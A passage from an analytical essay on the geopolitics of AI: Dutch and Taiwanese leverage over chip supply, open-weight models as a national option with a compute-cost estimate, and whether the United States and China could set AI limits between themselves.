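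The Netherlands and Taiwan have a different advantage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Either government could in principle stop the growth of the world's compute. So far, both have mostly supported American policy. After pressure from Washington, the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and Taiwan restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. Using this power against the United States would be far riskier, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons. These countries are more likely to gain a say in the details of chip controls than to set AI rules by threatening to withhold supplies.

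Open-weight models are the cheapest option. A country can download one, adapt it to its own language and keep using it even if the developer later changes its terms. Running it takes relatively few chips. A fleet of 10,000 H100e at 10% of its peak speed could process

(10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (140 × 10⁹) ≈ 14 million tokens a second

with the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier as an example. That is about 24,000 tokens a day for each person in a country of 50 million. Renting the fleet would cost about $150 million a year at OpenAI's estimated 2025 price, or nearly $400 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

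A country that uses an open-weight model would still depend on the developer for newer models. The model might also reflect the developer's choices about what it will discuss, which further training can only partly change. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so using them replaces some dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. Combining several options gives better protection than any one of them. A country with a modest number of AI chips and a choice of open models can reject terms that a country with neither would have to accept.

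### Whether two countries can settle the rules alone

The first argument for a bilateral settlement is that few organizations can train the most capable models. The five developers with the largest known chip fleets are all American, their closest rivals are mostly Chinese, and both governments have shown that they can override companies on chips. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore need perhaps a dozen companies to cooperate. Two governments can also negotiate more easily than nearly 200. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles without waiting for Britain, France and China, which also had nuclear weapons.

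This precedent is less helpful for AI than for missiles. In 1972 both countries built their own missiles and could count many of each other's by satellite. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions. Checking that would require inspections or the operator's records, and some of the chips are in other countries, which would have to agree. A limit on making chips would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

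Cheaper training also weakens any limit that only the United States and China enforce. The main training stage of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash used about $7 million of compute. Many companies in other countries could pay that, although they would also need skilled researchers and money for experiments and later training. An agreement on frontier models might hold for a few years before other countries could build models as capable as those it restricted.

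The two governments have even less control over how people in other countries use AI. The EU can require tests before a company sells a model there, a court in India can rule on copyright, and any government can decide what its hospitals or police may buy. Washington can pressure these governments, as it has by threatening tariffs, but it can't write their laws.

On this evidence, the United States and China could agree on a temporary limit on the largest training runs without many other countries, but they would need those countries' help to verify it and make it last. They could not settle the rules for AI use on their own. So far they have not tried either, since the dialogue's published terms cover exchanging views and reporting incidents.
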